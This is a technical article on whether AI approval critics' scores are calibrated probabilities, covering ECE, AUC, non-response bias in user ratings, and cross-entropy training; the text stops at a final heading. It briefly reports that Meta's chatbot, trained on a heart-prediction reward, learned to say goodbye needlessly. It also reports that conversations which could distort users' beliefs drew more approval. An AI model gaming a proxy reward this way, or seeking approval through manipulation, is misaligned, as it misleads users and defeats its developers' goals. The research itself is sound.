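# Reading a Classifier's Score as the Probability of User Approval, and Checking Its Calibration with Few Ratings

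## What it means for an approval score to be a probability

Many AI products let users judge what the AI writes, for example by giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, putting a heart on a message, or accepting a suggested line of code. A company that collects enough of these judgements can train a second model, called a critic, to predict them. The critic takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that is meant to predict whether the user will rate the response positively. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of approval if the critic is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 receive a positive rating. Similarly, if a weather forecast is calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%.

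### The critic and its uses

The positive event differs from product to product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes P[Love], a critic built at Meta for the company's chatbot. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and estimates the probability that the user will add a heart emoji. Users do so for about 0.1% of messages, so a calibrated P[Love] would score nearly everything close to zero, and a response scored 0.002 would be twice as likely as average to get a heart. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that reads the record of a coding agent's work, from the user's request to the point where the agent reports that it is finished, and predicts success. In the main experiments, success is based on how much of the agent's code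 survives into the final merged version and doesn't require the user to click on anything.

Developers use the score in several ways. They can use it to rank candidate responses. Wang and colleagues took coding tasks on which some of an agent's eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Choosing the attempt with the highest score solved 73.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.9% for choosing at random. Developers can also pass or block a single response by comparing its score with a cutoff. They can average the score over many responses to forecast the approval rate, as Han and colleagues did to judge new versions of their chatbot before release. Finally, they can use the score as a reward, which a language model is trained to increase. The critic is then called a reward model, and the language model being trained is called the policy.

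The idea of steering a system by predicted approval is older than these products. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent that works this way. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents* the agent, Arthur, has an overseer, Hugh. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it after thinking at length, and he takes the action with the highest expected rating. The scale is there, Christiano explains, to accommodate Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. If Hugh's only ratings are 0 and 1, the expected rating is the same number as the probability of a 1, which is what a critic tries to output. (Hugh's rating is hypothetical and considered, of course, where a user's click is real and often hasty.)

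Christiano also gives an example in which a correct estimate leads to a bad decision. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. The decision is bad because Hugh's scale gives a collapsed bridge and a needless detour the same 0. Christiano therefore suggests changing the rating. Hugh could mark down risky behaviour itself, or rate a disaster far below an excess of caution. A calibrated critic has the same limitation because it predicts the rating, even when the rating doesn't distinguish a disaster from a minor mistake.

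### Calibration, with an example

Write Y = 1 if the response receives a positive rating and Y = 0 if it does not, and write s for the score. The critic is calibrated if

E[Y | s] = s

for every score s that it gives. The left-hand side is the average of Y over all responses with score s. Since Y is either 0 or 1, this average is simply the share of those responses that users approve. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, state the condition in this form for probability forecasts of any kind.

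Taken as a function of s, the left-hand side is the calibration curve, c(s). A calibrated critic has c(s) = s, a straight diagonal line on a plot. Where the curve runs below the diagonal the scores are too high, and where it runs above they are too low. The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = E|c(s) − s|,

the average distance between curve and diagonal. The average runs over responses, so a gap at a common score counts for more than the same gap at a rare one.

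Suppose the critic scores 50 of 100 responses at 0.8, and users approve 40 of those. It scores the other 50 at 0.4, and users approve 20. The approval rates, 40/50 = 0.8 and 20/50 = 0.4, equal the scores, so both points on the calibration curve lie on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. The base rate, meaning the share of positive ratings over all responses, is 60/100 = 0.6. The average score is also 0.6. The two must be equal when the scores are calibrated, because averaging E[Y | s] = s over all scores gives E[Y] = E[s].

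The reverse does not hold. A critic that scored the same two groups at 0.9 and 0.3 would also average 0.6, but would be off by 0.1 on every response.

The example ignores sampling error by treating the observed approval rates as the true probabilities. It also has only two distinct scores. Real critics rarely output the same score twice, so in practice people group similar scores into bins, which introduces bias.

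### Ranking and individual probability

A different critic could give all 100 responses a score of 0.6. Users approve 60 of them, so E[Y | s = 0.6] = 0.6 and this critic is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for choosing between responses, because any cutoff passes all of them or none, and picking the best of eight answers by score means picking at random.

The constant critic lacks discrimination, the ability to score approved responses higher than unapproved ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen approved response scores higher than a randomly chosen unapproved one, with a tie counting as half. On the example, the original critic has an AUC of 0.71 and the constant critic has 0.50, which is chance level. Scores can also lose calibration without losing discrimination. Squaring the original scores turns 0.8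 into 0.64 and 0.4 into 0.16, which preserves their order and leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the scores much too low.

| Critic | Score for the first 50 (40 approved) | Score for the other 50 (20 approved) | Average score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stretched | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
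| Squared | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A calibrated score of 0.8 means that users approve 80% of the responses with that score, but the chance that a particular user will approve a particular response may be different. Suppose the 50 responses at 0.8 come from two kinds of request. Users are certain to approve the 25 responses of one kind, and they approve 60% of the 25 responses of the other. That makes 25 + 15 = 40 approvals out of 50, so the critic is calibrated at 0.8, even though the probability of approval is 1 for half of the responses and 0.6 for the other half.

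Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical version, in which a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 covers one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where 20% do. They distinguish three quantities: the score S, the true probability Q given everything in the input, and the calibrated score C, which is the average of Q over all cases with the same S. A score is calibrated when S equals C, but Q can still vary around C, and the grouping loss measures that variation. Under squared error, it is the variance of Q among cases with the same score, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the fifty responses above.

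Nobody can compute the grouping loss directly, because Q is unobserved. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound on it by splitting the cases with the same score into regions of the input space and comparing the fraction of positives in each. They found grouping loss this way in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data. A critic that serves many kinds of users and requests seems likely to have grouping loss too.

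A score of 0.8 is the right number to act on for someone who sees only the score, but not for someone who also knows the kind of request. Cases could be split further by the user's identity, the time of day and the user's mood, until each group holds one response and one click, and it isn't obvious where to stop. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: a single case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and no rule determines which frequency is "the" probability. Calibration settles the choice by convention, putting all cases with the same score in one group. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes this grouping by prediction as one of many ways to group cases.

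### When the scale matters and when the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether a reward model needs probabilities. They argue that its purpose is to find good responses, which only requires learning the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that keeps the order. They point out that neural classifiers are widely used for their accuracy even though they are overconfident, and they describe calibrated probabilities as a potentially harder goal than correct order. They are right about choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. If the scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, squaring them gives 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and the same answer still scores highest, so calibrating the scores would not improve the choice.

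A fixed cutoff can depend on the actual probability of approval. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, suggests edits that the programmer accepts by pressing Tab, and unwanted suggestions are distracting. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain work through the case in which a suggestion should appear only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. This reward is a simplified version of the one Cursor used, which also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the chance to show further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor trained the suggestion model itself on that reward instead of adding a separate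 filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a separate filter that in 2022 held back suggestions scoring below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that this score estimated the chance of acceptance, though the signal behind it is not public.

Under Cursor's rule, the squared critic from the table blocks the second group of 50 responses because their score of 0.16 is below the 0.25 cutoff. Users would approve 40% of these responses, so showing them would have gained 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 each on average. Spread over all 100 responses, the loss is 0.075 per response. Rossellini and colleagues prove a general limit on such losses: acting directly on the score loses at most the ECE, compared with the best possible rule that uses the same score. The ECE here is 0.20, well above the actual loss. A wrong scale causes a loss only when it moves a score across the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 there would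 have been no loss, because each group's squared score and true approval rate fall on the same side of it.

A team could keep the squared scores and still make the same decisions by moving the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.0625. But to find the new cutoff, the team needs ratings to learn which score corresponds to 25% approval, which is one point on the calibration curve. It needs ratings again whenever a change in costs moves the cutoff.

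Wang and colleagues tested what they call early stopping, in which the agent tries a task up to eight times and stops at the first attempt that scores above a fixed cutoff of 0.5. With their preferred critic, the agent stopped after 1.35 attempts on average and beat random choice by 17.7 points. With a critic trained on outcomes alone, it needed 1.76 attempts for a gain of 19.1 points. They take the smaller number of attempts as a sign of better calibration, but this is weak evidence, because a critic whose scores were all too high would also make the agent stop early. Distinguishing good calibration from inflated scores would require comparing the scores with success rates.

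Expected rates also depend on the scale of the scores. Han and colleagues averaged P[Love] over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of their chatbot, and the averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the reaction rates in live tests. This is good evidence that the average score predicts which version users will react to more warmly, and Han and colleagues recommend using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that would lower the rate. But multiplying every score by a hundred or adding a constant would not change the correlation, so it does not show how many hearts a version will earn. The average can be read as next month's reaction rate only if the scores are right at least on average.

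Comparison across prompts falls between the two camps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt never changes which of them is best, but can change which responses remain when a whole dataset is filtered by score. They trained otherwise identical reward models on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences between responses to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, and another learned only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the differences-only model was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when each model was used to select the top 30% of responses from all prompts together, the differences-only model's selection was worse by 0.118 rating points.

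This filter still needs only an order that holds across prompts, and Sun and colleagues define correct order to include pairs of responses to different prompts. So the result is evidence against testing a critic within single prompts, but it doesn't undermine their main argument. A fixed cutoff also needs a stable scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one part of a rating set. On a second, newer set, the same cutoff kept 46 to 60% for five of six reward models. An increase like this can mean that the scale has shifted, or that the newer responses are better, in which case a calibrated critic should pass more of them. The pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

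Tests of whether scores are comparable across conversations can also measure only ranking. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 responses from real conversations, with labels inferred mostly from what the user wrote next. They wanted scores to mean the same thing from one conversation to another, and tested whether the score predicts a positive or negative reception. Their model had a significantly higher AUC than conventional reward models. AUC depends only on how scores are ordered, so this is evidence that the scores rank responses usefully across conversations, but not that a given score is a probability.

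A score used as one of several rewards also needs more than the right order, though it does not strictly need to be calibrated. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot on P[Love] together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, each with its own weight. Squaring P[Love] would preserve its order but change how much helpfulness is lost in training for a small increase in P[Love]. Without calibration, developers can still try several weights and keep the one whose results they like, which is roughly what Han and colleagues did.

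Some systems need scores that are calibrated and also rank answers well. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning, to decide how many answers to draw for each question. Suppose the draws are independent and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one good answer. If each answer has a 0.8 chance of being good, two draws are enough; if the chance is 0.4, six are needed. Using the squared scores, 0.64 and 0.16, would raise those numbers to three and eighteen. Because the number of draws depends on the scale of the scores, the experiments use a calibrated version of the reward model to set that number, then the original, uncalibrated version to rank the answers.

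## What a user rating records and which ratings are missing

In the worked example, all 100 responses had a rating. Real products collect ratings for a small share of responses, sometimes fewer than one in a hundred, and the users who give them are not a random sample. Anyone checking a critic's calibration has to decide how to treat unrated responses, and that decision changes which probability the score should match.

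### Three events a critic might predict

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 users once each, and 60% of them are satisfied. Only 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up, while 6% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, perhaps because annoyance motivates people more than contentment does. The rest give no rating. The chatbot therefore receives 600 × 0.02 = 12 thumbs-up and 400 × 0.06 = 24 thumbs-down. The "probability of approval" could then mean the share of users who are satisfied (60%), the share of ratings that are thumbs-up (12/36, or about 33%), or the share of all answers that get a thumbs-up (12/1,000, or 1.2%).

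| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A positive rating, among all responses shown | 12/1,000 | 1.2% |
| A positive rating, among rated responses | 12/36 | 33.3% |
| Approval, if someone asked every user | 600/1,000 | 60% |

A critic can be perfectly calibrated for one of these events and badly miscalibrated for the other two. A response without a rating counts as Y = 0 under the first event, just like a thumbs-down, and is dropped from the data under the second. Under the third, the user who left no rating still has an opinion, but nobody recorded it.

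The gap between 60% and 33% is non-response bias, which also occurs in surveys when the people who return the form differ from those who don't. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of users does not reduce it. With 36 million clicks, a third would still be positive, though the error bars would be smaller.

Write a for the probability that the user approves of a response, r₁ for the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and r₀ for the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If people rate honestly, the share of positive ratings among rated responses is

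P(positive | rated) = a·r₁ / (a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀).

The odds of a positive rating are the odds of approval multiplied by r₁/r₀. In the example, the odds of approval are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and r₁/r₀ is 1/3, so the odds of a positive rating are 0.5, which is a probability of one third.

If r₁/r₀ is the same for every response, a critic of the second event still ranks responses correctly by approval, but its scores are on the wrong scale. With a ratio of one third, approval probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 become scores of 0.125, 0.33 and 0.75. If the ratio varies, the ranking can change too. For example, 4% of satisfied and 2% of dissatisfied users might leave a rating in casual chats, compared with 1% and 4% for coding questions. Ratings would then be 67% positive for a chat response that half of users approve of, but only 50% positive for a coding answer that 80% approve of. A critic trained on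 these ratings would score the chat response higher, even though fewer users approve of it.

We can't calculate r₁ and r₀ from the ratings alone. Given only the 12 thumbs-up, the 24 thumbs-down and the 964 silent users, approval could be anywhere from 1.2%, if every silent user was dissatisfied, to 97.6%, if every silent user was satisfied. Narrowing that range requires either making an assumption about the silent users or asking some of them.

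Which event the score should predict depends on how the team will use it. To forecast how many thumbs-up a new version will collect, a team needs the first event. To decide whether an answer is good enough to show, it usually wants the third. A critic trained on a dataset of thumbs-up and thumbs-down learns the second, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. Some products avoid the problem of missing ratings. When Cursor shows a suggested edit, the programmer either presses Tab or doesn't, so every suggestion shown has an outcome.

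### How often chatbot users rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 regular users of Cider Chat, the coding assistant in Google's internal code editor, for nine weeks in spring 2025. They had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totaling about 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. So two months of use by several hundred people can yield only about 200 ratings for checking a critic.

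Visitors to a public demonstration rated more often. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on an open website in August 2022, and the launch paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), gives the share of turns that drew each kind of feedback. Those shares add up to ratings on 6.6% of turns from the smaller version and 7.0% from the larger one, and 52% and 57% of those ratings, respectively, were positive. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a later and much larger set of 2.8 million messages, users liked about 2% and disliked about 2%, and only 31% of users ever rated anything.

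Ratings of newer assistants look more favourable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 563,612 ratings that users of Anthropic's Claude.ai gave between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that 79.8% were positive.

For ChatGPT, we have only a second-hand figure of 86 likes to 14 dislikes. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits it to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) and uses it to simulate user feedback. *MemoryBench* combines this split with a figure that 6.5% of users give feedback, which it credits to the BlenderBot launch paper. But that paper counts turns, not users, and its likes and dislikes were nearly equal. Since the meaning of the 6.5% figure changed when it was cited, the 86-to-14 split is weaker evidence than the direct count from Claude.

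| Product | Signal | Share of responses with the signal | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 at launch, larger version (*BlenderBot 3*) | thumbs | 7.0% of turns | 57% |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 (Xu and colleagues) | thumbs | about 4% of messages | about half |
| Cider Chat, 2025 (Nam and colleagues) | thumbs | 0.6% of turns | – |
| Claude.ai, 2024–25 (Sharma and colleagues) | thumbs | – | 79.8% |
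| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | heart | about 0.1% of messages | no negative option |

The 79.8% figure is Claude's approval rate only if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating. The same ratings would imply 92% approval if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to leave one, and 57% if satisfied users were.

BlenderBot is an old and weak chatbot, but its data are unusually helpful here because they give rough values for all three events. Xu and colleagues counted users' clicks and also paid three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample, taking the majority verdict. The crowdworkers judged 83% of the sampled messages good. Users liked about 2% of all messages and about half of the messages they rated.

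Part of the gap between 83% and one half comes from which messages users chose to rate. The crowdworkers called 82.5% of the unrated messages good, and 89.7% of the liked ones. For disliked messages, the share ranged from 38% when the user marked the message as off topic to 71% when the user picked "other". Weighting these figures by how common each kind of rating was gives about 68% for all rated messages. So the rated messages were worse on average than the unrated ones, which accounts for a drop of about 15 points. The remaining drop of nearly 20 points, from 68% to about half, is between two sets of judgments of the same messages, and it comes from users being harsher than the crowdworkers.

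A crowdworker reading someone else's conversation can't tell whether the answer helped the person who asked, so 83% is only a stand-in for what users would have said if asked. Agreement between crowdworkers and users also varies. In the launch paper, which drew on the smaller version of the chatbot, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes, while the later figures work out to 90% and about 51%. The division into 15 and 20 points is therefore rough, though both causes are probably real.

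Developers can collect more opinions from users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each one and found an opinion in about 8% of turns, thirteen times as many as had a thumbs rating. But about 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, so a critic trained on the turns with opinions would put the base rate of approval at about one in eight. Nam and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that users have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing from praising a good one. The model's labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked by hand, so mislabelling adds further error to the base rate.

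All of these signals record an opinion at one moment. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions to the AI. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-up more often than normal. Some users in the wider study sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The severe cases are rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They matter to the definition of Y because asking the same users a week later would measure a fourth event, and a critic calibrated to the click could be miscalibrated for that event.

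### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

P[Love], the critic that Han and colleagues built at Meta, predicts whether a user will leave a heart on a message. To leave one, the user holds a finger on the message and picks the emoji. About 999 in 1,000 messages get no heart, and each of these counts as Y = 0, whether the user hated it, found it useful but moved on, or had never discovered the emoji menu.

Han and colleagues chose hearts over the thumbs buttons after checking how each signal correlated with users returning. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. This is a reasonable way to pick a signal, but it doesn't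 show that earning more hearts would make users stay, because people who already like a product may both react more and stay longer.

They trained the critic on one million examples from live traffic, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 with an added classification layer. They included 100,000 examples with hearts. A random million would have contained about a thousand, so this raised the share from 0.1% to 10%. On 5,000 later conversations the critic had an AUC of 0.85, so it separates messages with and without hearts fairly well.

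The correlation of 0.95 between average score and live reaction rate is based on only ten versions of the chatbot, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.80 to 0.99, is strong. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, however, so scores can correlate strongly with the reaction rate and still be far too high. In Han and colleagues' data, the baseline chatbot had an average P[Love] score of 0.0221 on a fixed set of prompts but earned hearts on about 0.1% of messages (0.001) in live use, so the scores were about 22 times too high. The prompts may not have matched live traffic exactly, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The more likely cause is the extra hearts in the training data, for which there is a standard correction.

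Han and colleagues also write that they checked calibration and that the curves "look reasonable", which may be true on their test set. At the live rate, 5,000 conversations would contain about five hearts, too few to measure an AUC precisely, so the test set was probably enriched with hearts in the same way as the training set. The scores could closely match the observed shares in such data, but the curves would then be right for a population in which one message in ten gets a heart, a much higher rate than in the live product.

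Even with its scale corrected, P[Love] would still predict hearts rather than approval. High-scoring responses were often farewells or warm, emotional encouragement. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the notation above, the probability of a heart is a·r₁, the chance that the user approves times the chance that an approving user reacts. A farewell can score high because r₁ is high when the user has nothing left to ask, even if users like it no more than an earlier, useful answer. Han and colleagues found that a chatbot trained to raise this score said goodbye needlessly. The critic was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

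Users seldom put a heart on a message that declines their request, even when declining is right, and P[Love] sometimes gave these valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead. If refusals earn fewer hearts, a calibrated P[Love] has to score them lower, so the low scores are not a calibration error. The problem is using hearts to measure how good a response is.

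### Merged and surviving code

Wang and colleagues avoided ratings for their coding critic because a rating can reflect a surface impression, an accidental click, or ignorance of a bug that turns up later. They worked with 151,837 segments, the stretches of work that the critic scores. One possible label is whether the project accepted the pull request, the bundle of changes that the segment contributed to. The other is code survival, the fraction of the segment's new and changed lines that remain after merging. Their main experiments use code survival.

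Merging is the cruder label because every segment behind a merged pull request counts as a success, even if the user later discarded its code. Survival labels each segment separately, but it requires a commit (a saved set of changes) that can be traced to the segment. Only 4% of segments have a survival label and 6% have a merge label. The unlabelled segments are unlikely to be a random sample, because a segment has no commit if the agent only explained something or if the user discarded the work before committing it. A critic trained on survival therefore estimates the chance of success among segments whose code was committed, which resembles the second event more than the third.

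The probability of success depends heavily on which of the two labels is used. Wang and colleagues' results imply that about 75% of the labelled test segments succeed by the merge label and about 54% by the survival label. These rates can be inferred because several of their critics predicted success for nearly every segment at the cutoff used, so the share of those predictions that came true is close to the base rate. The survival label covers only 1,083 of the 1,547 test segments, so the two groups are largely but not exactly the same. Still, a critic whose average score was right for merging would probably be about 20 points too high for survival.

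Wang and colleagues also trained critics on benchmark tasks alone, where automated tests decide whether the agent has succeeded. These tasks are plentiful, and every attempt has a label. The resulting critics predicted real outcomes no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for survival. Passing tests is evidently different from producing code that people keep. The best critic trained on real outcomes reached an AUC of 0.69 for survival. It also learned to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour, such as insufficient testing, which a language model had labelled for every segment.

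Training on real outcomes was not enough, because the AUC also depended on how success was defined. The 0.69 came from counting a segment as a success only if all of its code survived. When Wang and colleagues counted survival of at least half the code as success, and changed nothing else, the AUC fell to 0.54. When they trained the critic to predict the surviving fraction directly, it was 0.51. They conclude that survival is a better label than merging because it gave an AUC of 0.69 against 0.58, but those critics also learned the 24 features. For critics trained on the outcome alone, the AUCs were 0.65 and 0.64, a difference well within the margin of error for a test set of this size. The evidence that benchmark success fails to predict real outcomes is stronger than the evidence that either real label is better than the other.

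### When users disagree

People also differ over the same response. If 70 of 100 users would approve a given answer to a given prompt, the target probability is 0.7, and a critic with unlimited data should output 0.7, even though each rating is 0 or 1. A low or middling score can therefore mean either a mediocre answer or one that some people love and others dislike.

The target probability is an average over users, so it depends on who they are. Suppose 60% of a coding tool's users are beginners, who approve one style of answer 90% of the time, and 40% are experts, who approve it 40% of the time. The overall probability of approval is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. If experts grow to 60% of users, it falls to 0.60. A critic's score of 0.70 for these answers is then ten points too high, although neither the answers nor anyone's taste has changed.

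The people who rate a product can be a different mix from its users as a whole. If the experts in the original mix rate three times as often as the beginners, they supply two thirds of the ratings, and the positive share among ratings is 0.57 instead of 0.70. This happens even if satisfaction doesn't affect whether a given person rates. Sharma and colleagues report that potentially harmful patterns became more common in Claude's feedback data over the year, and they list a change in who gives feedback among the possible reasons.

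Rating habits clearly differ between groups in BlenderBot's data. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers called 77% of the chatbot's messages good in these conversations, compared with 85.5% in ordinary ones. Likes fell by much more proportionally, from 2.6% of messages to 1.5%. That is about 3.0 likes per hundred good messages in ordinary conversations and 1.9 in adversarial ones. A critic of the first event that could recognise an adversarial user would be right to lower its score for a good answer, because that user is less likely to press the button.

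Developers often treat disagreement as noise and remove it. Xu and colleagues dropped the feedback of users whose ratings clashed too often with a trained model's predictions. This raised the critic's accuracy at matching crowdworkers from 80.7% to 82.0%. Some of those users were surely trying to mislead the chatbot, but others may have had unusual tastes. Removing such users changes the quantity being estimated from the share of all users who approve to the share of typical users who approve.

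Using majority votes as labels also shifts the approval probability. If each person has a 0.7 chance of approving a response, the majority of three approves with probability 3(0.7)² − 2(0.7)³ = 0.784. A critic calibrated to majority verdicts should therefore score this response at 0.78, which is too high as a prediction for one user. If 30% of people approve a response, the critic should score it at 0.22, which is too low.

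The accuracy figures for BlenderBot's critic come from an even more selective test set, which kept only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed. This is a reasonable way to test whether a critic can recognise clearly good and clearly bad messages. But it would have removed most of the messages that divide people, which are the ones that should score near 0.5 or 0.7, so high accuracy on the rest is little evidence that scores in the middle of the scale are well calibrated.

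## How cross-entropy training aims at the probability

Once a team has decided which event Y stands for, it has to train the critic so that its score matches the probability of that event. The training data contain only ratings of 0 or 1, not probabilities. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, also called log loss. This works without probabilities in the data because the score with the lowest average loss is the true probability.

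### Where the loss is lowest

For one rated response, the log loss is −ln s if the rating is positive and −ln(1 − s) if it isn't. In other words, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to what actually happened. A score of 0.9 costs 0.105 if the user approves and 2.303 if the user doesn't. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.)

Suppose the response has an approval probability of p. Its expected loss is

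L(s) = −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

Differentiating with respect to s gives

L′(s) = −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / (s(1 − s)).

The denominator is positive for every s between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as s − p. The loss falls until s reaches p and then rises, so its only minimum is at s = p. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.693 at s = 0.5, 0.611 at s = 0.7 and 0.765 at s = 0.9.

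The training loss is an average over many responses. If the critic could score each response independently, the average would be lowest when every score equalled that response's p. If the critic can't distinguish two kinds of response, it must give both the same score. The score that minimises the loss is then their combined approval rate, which is still calibrated.

In this derivation, p is the probability of whatever event is recorded in the training data, and this probability may differ from the share of satisfied users.

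### Proper scoring rules

A loss with this property is a proper scoring rule: no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, note that log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For the Brier score, the squared difference between score and rating, the expected loss is

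p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on s, and the squared term is zero only at s = p.

Absolute error looks like an equally reasonable choice, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + (1 − 2p)s,

which is a straight line in s, so the minimum is at one end of the scale. If p is 0.7, the best score is 1. A critic that minimised absolute error would output 1 whenever more than half of users approve and 0 whenever fewer than half do.

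| Score, when 70% of users approve | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.611** | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest on average when the score equals the true probability, but they weight errors differently, which matters for rare events such as hearts on Meta's chatbot. Suppose 0.1% of messages get a heart and a critic scores all of them at 0.0001, ten times too low. Compared with a correct score of 0.001, this raises the expected log loss by 18% but the expected Brier score by less than 0.1%. Training on the Brier score would therefore do little to correct the error.

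### Splitting the loss into two parts

A low log loss doesn't show that a critic is calibrated, because the loss also depends on how well the scores separate approved from unapproved responses. To see the two effects, take all responses with the same score s and write c for the share of them that users approve, which is the height of the calibration curve at s. Their average log loss is −c ln s − (1 − c) ln(1 − s), which equals

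[c ln(c/s) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − s))] + [−c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)].

The first bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the calibration curve and the score, which is zero if s = c and positive otherwise. The second bracket is the entropy of the rating, which is the uncertainty that remains even if you know the score and the calibration curve. Averaging each bracket over all scores splits the total loss into a calibration part and what Berta and colleagues call the refinement part.

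Suppose a critic gives a score of s = 0.9 to a set of responses with an approval rate of c = 0.7. The average cross-entropy loss on these responses is 0.765 nats, made up of a calibration part of 0.154 and a refinement part of 0.611. Changing the score to 0.7 would remove the calibration part, about a fifth of the total. To reduce the refinement part, the critic would have to separate the responses users dislike from the rest. For the Brier score, the calibration part is (s − c)² = 0.04 and the refinement part is c(1 − c) = 0.21.

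In the first worked example, users approved 40 of one group of 50 responses and 20 of the other. The four critics in that example show that a critic can do well on one part and poorly on another.

| Critic | Scores for the two groups | Calibration part | Refinement part | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Stretched | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
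| Constant | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Squared | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.113 | 0.587 | 0.700 |

The stretched critic is miscalibrated but has a lower loss than the constant critic, which is perfectly calibrated. For most purposes, a team would be right to choose the stretched critic despite its worse calibration. The squared critic ranks responses as well as the original but has a higher loss than a critic that can't rank at all.

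The three critics that separate the groups have the same refinement part, because relabelling the scores doesn't change the information they carry. Berta and colleagues use this to interpret the calibration part as the amount the loss would fall if the best possible function were applied to every score. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error by fitting such a function and measuring how much the loss falls.

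### Why a real network can miss the target

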